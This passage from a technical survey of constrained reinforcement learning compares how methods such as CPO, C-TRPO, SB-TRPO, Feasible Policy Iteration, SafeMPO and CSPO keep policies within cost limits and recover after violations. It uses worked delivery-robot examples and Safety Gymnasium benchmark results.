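The CarButton results show that these methods are far from dependably guaranteeing that the limit holds. None of them learned to do the task usefully within the cost limit of 25. Only TRPO-Lagrangian and CPPO-PID finished below it, and their returns were about zero and −1.2. C-TRPO earned a return of 1.0, but its final cost was 36.8.

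Across all 80 combinations of method and task, only P3O on HumanoidVelocity had a typical cost regret of zero. Regret measures the total size of the violations, not how many policies were unsafe, and it includes any period in which an untrained policy starts above the limit. Even so, these methods don't keep every update feasible in practice. The results are also very uncertain with 5 seeds. For C-TRPO on PointGoal, the interval for the final cost runs from 26 to 45.

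C3PO, the first-order successor to C-TRPO, is designed to produce at least a feasible final policy, and its penalty follows a schedule during training. Milosevic and colleagues compared it with CPO, C-TRPO, P3O, PPO-Lagrangian, CPPO-PID and P2BPO, another penalty method. They report that C3PO performed better and controlled the limit more tightly than existing on-policy methods, although it ended above the limit on two of the eight tasks.

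### Off-policy learning

Methods that reuse old data need less new experience, but their critics evaluate the current policy using data that other policies collected. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* gives this mismatch as the reason its DDPG versions had more trouble with tight limits.

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) suggests two reasons why off-policy Lagrangian methods oscillate. One is the cycle seen in the delivery example, where the multiplier falls as soon as the policy is safe. The other is that the critics may be unreliable inside the safe region if most of their training data come from outside it.

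Their method adds a guide to the policy network's training. When the cost critic predicts that an action is unsafe, the algorithm samples small random changes to the action. It picks the one that best balances a small change with a small predicted violation, then trains the policy towards the changed action. Unlike a safety layer, the guide never replaces an action the agent takes.

To correct for critic error, the method subtracts an estimated offset, which is the critic's average prediction over a batch of states minus the average cost of complete runs in the current round of training. The batch includes states from the middle of runs, so the first average covers partial runs while the second covers only complete ones. Suppose the critic is perfect, there is no discounting, and every run costs 20, spread evenly over time. The average remaining cost from a random step is then about 10, so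 the estimated offset is $10-20=-10$, and the correction raises every prediction by 10. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and call the offset a heuristic, not an unbiased estimate of the error.

Adding the guide to two off-policy Lagrangian methods reportedly reduced violations and oscillations substantially on several Safety Gymnasium tasks, with similar or better returns. This suggests that the guide can make off-policy training safer, but it does not guarantee that individual updates are safe, because the guide depends on the same learned critic.

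### Is the update rule or the critic to blame?

CPO's violations may result from its approximations, since it linearizes the network and predicts costs from the old policy's states. In their work on C-TRPO, Milosevic and colleagues also point to noisy cost estimates, and note that CPO's limit affects an update only when the policy is already close to the boundary. Replacing CPO's constraint with a Lyapunov one may not help much, because the Lyapunov guarantee also requires accurate critics.

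Halving a small update cuts the error from changed state visits to about a quarter, but it only halves the error from inaccurate cost values and doesn't reduce error in the measured cost of the current policy. With small trust regions, estimation error is therefore likely to be an important cause of violations. For example, if the total cost of a run has a standard deviation of 10 and the agent measures it over 20 runs, the standard error is about 2.2, which is 9% of a limit of 25. An algorithm that aims exactly for the limit will often miss it by that much, whatever constraint it uses.

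The C-TRPO experiments give some support to both explanations. When Milosevic and colleagues added more random noise to the cost critic on AntVelocity, cost regret rose, so critic error does cause violations. But C-TRPO estimates costs in much the same way as CPO and had far less regret on some tasks, even when they removed its special recovery rule and gave it to CPO instead. So the update rule also matters, probably because C-TRPO slows down before it reaches the limit, which leaves room for errors.

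Neither the C-TRPO nor the C3PO comparison includes a Lyapunov or linear-programming method. Milosevic and colleagues consider the exact linear program inapplicable once the policy is a neural network. CPO is closely related to parameter projection, so its results are a rough guide to how that method would perform. No method in the comparisons is similarly close to action projection or safe DQN, so the claim that they hold limits better than current methods is untested on these benchmarks.

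The 25 × 25 grid would be well suited to distinguishing the two explanations. It has only 625 cells and known transition probabilities, so a researcher can compute the exact safety cost of any policy, even a neural network. The researcher could run CPO and a Lyapunov method from the same feasible policy, once with learned cost critics and once with exact cost values, and count the unsafe policies over many seeds. They could also run CPO with and without its line search, and the Lyapunov method with and without distillation.

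If both methods became safe with exact values, the cause of the violations would be errors in the critics. If only CPO kept breaking the limit, the cause would be its update rule, and the Lyapunov constraint would have a real advantage. If the Lyapunov method failed only with distillation, the cause would be the policy network. On larger tasks, a researcher could average over many simulated runs of each new policy, before the agent adopts it, instead of using exact values.

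## How to return to safety once the limit is broken

Neural-network policies sometimes exceed the limit, and often do early in training. Safe policy iteration, OptPess-LP, DOPE and IPO don't cover this case because they all need a safe policy to start from. The equal share per step and the exact linear program don't need one, but they require step costs or transition probabilities that a deep learning agent usually doesn't have.

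A safe starting policy is sometimes easy to find. If a robot can stand still, doing so may be safe, and an engineer can train the network to copy that behavior. In most deep learning experiments, however, the network starts with random parameters and may need many updates before it first satisfies the limit.

### Should an unsafe policy pursue reward?

When a policy is too far over the limit, CPO lowers the safety cost and ignores reward. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed limit is too strict early in training, because the agent can't work on reward until it has fully met the limit, which makes it overly conservative and slow to learn.

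The reply is that an unsafe policy shouldn't be improved for reward at all. If the robot learns on the job, every update it spends above the limit puts people at risk. It can pursue reward once it is safe. Suppose that, on the original map with a limit of 0.2 bumps, the delivery robot takes each shortcut on 90% of its trips. With $\delta=0.01$, CPO needs about six recovery steps, during which the saving falls from 4.5 minutes to 2.8. Normal updates then recover most of the lost saving by shifting the robot from the second shortcut to the first, and the saving approaches the best feasible value of 4 minutes.

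This reply fails if recovery never ends, which can happen when the limit is zero. Suppose the first shortcut has no bumps but leads to the second junction, where the second shortcut has a 0.2 chance of a bump. If the policy takes the first shortcut with probability $p$ and, at the second junction, takes the second with probability $q$, the expected number of bumps is $0.2pq$. The best policy with no bumps takes only the first shortcut and saves 4 minutes. But lowering either $p$ or $q$ reduces the expected number of bumps, so a recovery step lowers both, even though the first shortcut is harmless.

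Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) prove in *SB-TRPO* that CPO gets trapped in an example of this kind. They measure KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, which is infinite if the new policy drops an action completely. The robot can therefore never reduce the probability of the second shortcut to zero, so it never leaves recovery. If both probabilities start at 0.5 and the policy updates are very small, the probability of the first shortcut settles at 1/3 and the robot saves only 1.3 minutes.

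### Asking for a fraction of the possible reduction

SB-TRPO asks for less at each update. Let $c_k^*$ be the lowest safety cost of any policy in the trust region. The update maximizes reward subject to

$$J_c(\pi)\le J_c(\pi_k)-\beta\big(J_c(\pi_k)-c_k^*\big),\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi)\le\delta.$$

The new policy must achieve at least a fraction $\beta$ of the largest possible reduction in cost, and can otherwise be chosen to increase reward. With $\beta=1$, this rule becomes CPO with a zero limit, including its recovery step, except that it breaks ties in favour of reward.

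Wagner and colleagues prove that the exact update converges to the lowest possible cost in any finite problem. If $\beta<1$, it also converges to the best reward among the lowest-cost policies. The proof uses the fact that averaging two occupancy measures also averages their costs and rewards. If zero-cost policies exist but the updates settle at one that isn't the best, there is a better zero-cost policy nearby. Mixing its visits, with weight $\beta$, into the current policy's visits removes a fraction $\beta$ of the current cost, so the mixture meets the constraint and the update can improve the reward. With $\beta=1$, the mixture would be the better policy itself, which may be at infinite KL divergence from the current policy because it drops the unsafe action.

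For a neural network, the method computes the best step for reward, $\Delta_r$, and the best step for lowering cost, $\Delta_c$, each within the trust region. It then takes the weighted average

$$\Delta=(1-\mu)\Delta_r+\mu\Delta_c,\qquad \mu=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{b^\top\Delta_r-\beta\,b^\top\Delta_c}{b^\top\Delta_r-b^\top\Delta_c}\Big\},$$

where $b$ is the gradient of the safety cost. This is the smallest weight on $\Delta_c$ that achieves the required reduction in the linearized cost. With exact gradients, a small enough step in this direction lowers the cost. The step also doesn't lower the reward if $\Delta_c$ is at most 90 degrees from the reward gradient.

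In the zero-limit example, that angle is more than 90 degrees at first. The table shows the first update with $\beta=0.75$ and $\delta=0.01$.

| Policy | First shortcut | Second shortcut | Expected bumps | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 2.25 |
| After pure recovery | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.036 | 1.98 |
| After the exact linearized update | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.039 | 2.23 |
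| After the weighted average | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.039 | 2.08 |

The exact update makes the harmless shortcut slightly more likely. The weighted average still makes it less likely, because averaging the two steps doesn't use the whole trust region. Once the other shortcut is rare, the two goals conflict much less, and the weighted average also makes the harmless shortcut more likely.

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks. They set every cost limit to zero and trained for 20 million steps with 5 seeds. The safe reward below is the average return when any run with a violation counts as zero.

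| Method | Car Circle: safe reward | Safe runs | Point Goal: safe reward | Safe runs | Hopper Velocity: safe reward | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 99% | 1.6 | 68% | 860 | 100% |
| CPO | 0.96 | 99% | −1.3 | 86% | 880 | 100% |
| C-TRPO | 0.54 | 97% | −2.2 | 88% | 4.2 | 100% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11 | 81% | 0.09 | 79% | 72 | 60% |

CPO's results on Car Circle and Point Goal support the objection to pure recovery. Most of its updates were also at 90 degrees or more to the reward gradient, which suggests that it spent much of training in recovery. But CPO did just as well as SB-TRPO on Hopper Velocity. On Point Goal, SB-TRPO got more reward partly by being less safe, with an average cost of 18 compared with 9.3 for CPO.

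Part of CPO's trouble comes from the zero limit. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit to 15, C-TRPO had a safe reward of 1.2 and 66% safe runs on Point Goal, close to SB-TRPO's result. But on Swimmer Velocity, the same change cut C-TRPO's safe runs from 97% to about 1%, because a limit of 15 allows a violation in every run. So a single positive limit doesn't suit all tasks.

SB-TRPO isn't designed for positive limits, because it keeps lowering the cost even when the policy is within the limit. On the original map, it would make the delivery robot give up both shortcuts. Wagner and colleagues also assume that training happens in simulation, and they don't address safety during training.

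### Pursuing reward only in safe states

Feasible Policy Iteration (FPI) chooses between reward and recovery separately at each state. It applies to rules that must hold at every step, such as never hitting a wall. A policy's feasible region is the set of states from which the policy never breaks the rule. From some states, no policy is safe. For example, a robot that needs two metres to stop can't avoid a wall one metre ahead.

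Each iteration has three steps:

1. Compute the reward values of the current policy.
2. Compute a feasibility function that is zero inside the feasible region and positive outside it. One choice is $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation.
3. Inside the region, choose the action with the best reward among those that keep the agent in the region. Outside it, choose the action that minimizes the feasibility function and ignore reward.

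If the values are exact, the feasible region never shrinks. An agent that starts inside it stays there under the new policy, and every state in the region satisfies the constraint. Outside the region, the feasibility function never rises, and a state joins the region when its value reaches zero. The reward values of states inside the region never fall. Yang and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the largest feasible region and the best reward obtainable within it.

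FPI recovers where CPO gets stuck. The theory assumes deterministic transitions, so suppose the second shortcut always causes a bump and the robot's initial policy takes both shortcuts. Neither junction is in the feasible region, and the first update drops both shortcuts. Both junctions are now safe, so the second update restores the first shortcut, which saves the robot 4 minutes without a bump. Ignoring reward during recovery does no lasting harm here because recovery ends as soon as the junctions are safe.

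Yang and colleagues report zero violations on low-dimensional tasks, and fewer violations and better rewards than existing methods on high-dimensional ones. With neural networks, the feasibility function is an estimate. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, proves that the bound on the estimate's error grows as violations become a smaller share of the data. A safer policy collects fewer violations to learn from, which can make the next estimate worse and the policy less safe again.

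### Contracting towards the safe set

*SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) improves safety incrementally instead of projecting the policy directly onto the feasible set. Each update first solves a nonparametric problem, whose solution doesn't have to be the output of a particular network and is guaranteed to contract towards the safe set. The algorithm then trains the policy network to clone this solution. Mattick and colleagues argue that this makes training more stable early on, when the policy hasn't yet learned where the limits are.

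A simple calculation shows how the two stages interact. Suppose the first stage leaves at most a fraction $\rho$ of the excess cost, and cloning adds an error of at most $\zeta$. Then

$$e_{k+1}\le\rho\,e_k+\zeta,$$

and repeated updates bring the excess down to at most $\zeta/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho=0.5$ and a cloning error of 0.01 bumps, a delivery robot that starts 0.2 bumps over the limit goes to at most 0.11 over, then 0.065, and eventually 0.02. Without cloning error, the excess would shrink to zero. Slower contraction makes the remaining excess larger, because errors have more time to accumulate.

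Mattick and colleagues prove that a general class of such incremental methods converges to the safe set. They report that even the simplest algorithm from their theory matches or beats highly tuned baselines in difficult constrained environments.

*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also addresses problems caused by the initial policy and by approximation errors. The method combines a penalty with a trust region, splits the optimization into smaller problems and uses only first-order information. The paper reports better reward and constraint satisfaction than the baselines on most tasks.

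### A correction scaled to the size of the violation

A Lagrange multiplier also brings an unsafe policy back within the limit, but it acts late and can overshoot, as Yang, Wang and colleagues note in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025). *CSPO* adds a second correction that responds immediately.

Let $e=J_c(\pi_k)-d$ be the excess over the limit. The shortest step $\Delta$ to the linearized boundary solves

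$$\min_\Delta\ \tfrac12\|\Delta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad e+b^\top\Delta=0.$$

Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $\Delta=-\nu b$ for some number $\nu$. Substituting this into the constraint gives $\nu=e/\|b\|^2$, so

$$\Delta=-\frac{e}{\|b\|^2}\,b.$$

The length of the step is $e/\|b\|$. If the cost changes quickly with the parameters, a short step is enough, and a longer one would overshoot. CSPO aims to remove only a fraction $\alpha$ of the excess at a time, because the gradients are noisy. It adds a penalty to the training loss whose gradient at the current policy is $\alpha e\,b/\|b\|^2$. The ordinary multiplier contributes $\lambda b$, so together they act like a single multiplier

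$$\lambda_{\mathrm{eff}}=\lambda+\frac{\alpha\max(0,e)}{\|b\|^2}.$$

The extra term disappears once the policy is safe, so the solutions that satisfy the usual first-order conditions are the same as in the original constrained problem.

On the original delivery map, suppose the robot takes both shortcuts and $\lambda$ starts at 0 with a step size of 5. Then $e=0.2$ and $\|b\|^2=0.08$, so with $\alpha=0.85$ the extra term is about 2.1. An effective multiplier above 5 is enough to discourage the second shortcut, and CSPO reaches this when $\lambda=3$. If the robot fully optimizes each objective, CSPO's first three policies cause 0.4 bumps each, and the next three cause about 0.39, 0.30 and 0.25. The Lagrangian method stays at 0.4 bumps for five updates and then drops to 0.2.

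The cost regret is 1.0 for both methods. CSPO's extra term vanishes at the limit, so $\lambda$ still has to rise to 5 without its help, and it rises only by the step size times the excess. In general, if the multiplier starts at $\lambda_0$ and has to end at $\lambda^*$, the cost regret is at least $(\lambda^*-\lambda_0)$ divided by the step size. CSPO can reduce violations from overshooting, but it can't reduce the cost regret below this minimum.

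The strength of the correction also depends on the units of reward. If the robot measured its savings in seconds, $\lambda$ would have to reach 300 instead of 5, but the extra term would still be 2.1. An implementation therefore needs to put reward and cost on suitable scales.

### How quickly CSPO recovers

*CSPO* tests its method against eleven others on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25, 5 seeds and 10 million training steps. It sets $\alpha$ to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. CSPO ended within the limit on all nine tasks, usually with the best return among the methods that did so. On HalfCheetah, however, its return was 2,008, compared with 2,871 for FOCOPS, which was also within the limit. On CarButton, CSPO's return was only 0.7.

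The paper also introduces three measures of recovery. Time to safety is the number of training epochs (20,000 steps each) from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the limit. Reward preservation is the return after recovery divided by the return before it. Violation frequency is the fraction of epochs with a cost above the limit, not counting the first 30% of training.

The table compares CSPO with PPO-Lagrangian and APPO, a Lagrangian method with an added quadratic penalty. The paper's violation counts are probably counts of unsafe epochs, because 123 separate violations lasting about five epochs each wouldn't fit into 500 epochs of training.

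| Task | Time to safety: CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | APPO | Violations: CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 66 | 112 | 116 |
| PointButton | 3.7 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 104 | 83 | 145 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 14.0 | 4.6 | 123 | 122 | 139 |
| Humanoid | 4.9 | 9.7 | 4.2 | 101 | 140 | 135 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 26.3 | 3.2 | 40 | 110 | 84 |
| Hopper | 2.3 | 20.7 | 3.0 | 13 | 83 | 129 |

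CSPO recovered fastest on six of the nine tasks, and APPO was faster on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. *CSPO* attributes the slower recoveries to caution in regions where the cost is steep. On Humanoid, recovery took 6.2 epochs in steep regions and 2.3 in flat ones. Reward preservation was between 0.96 and 1.01 on all tasks except Swimmer, where it was 0.91.

Fast recovery didn't always mean fewer violations. On Ant, CSPO recovered almost three times as fast as PPO-Lagrangian but had the same number of violations, so it must have crossed the limit more often. CSPO also depends on accurate cost gradients, which are hard to estimate when violations are rare or sudden.

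### What the recovery measures leave out

None of the three measures includes the size of a violation. Suppose one agent exceeds the limit by 1 for ten epochs and another exceeds it by 100 for two. The second has a shorter time to safety and a lower violation frequency, but its cost regret is 200, compared with 10 for the first. An agent that crosses the limit every other epoch would also have a short time to safety, although it never stays safe.

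Reward preservation is unreliable when returns are near zero or negative. If the return falls from −1 to −2, the ratio is 2, which looks like an improvement. Violation frequency leaves out the early epochs, so it is a poor measure of how an agent recovers from a random start.

Even cost regret doesn't measure the severity of a single accident, because it uses average costs and many safe runs can hide a disastrous one. In the Goal and Push tasks, the cost of touching a hazard also ignores severity: it is 1 whether the robot brushes against the hazard or hits it at full speed. The office-navigation experiment accounts for this difference by basing the cost on speed.
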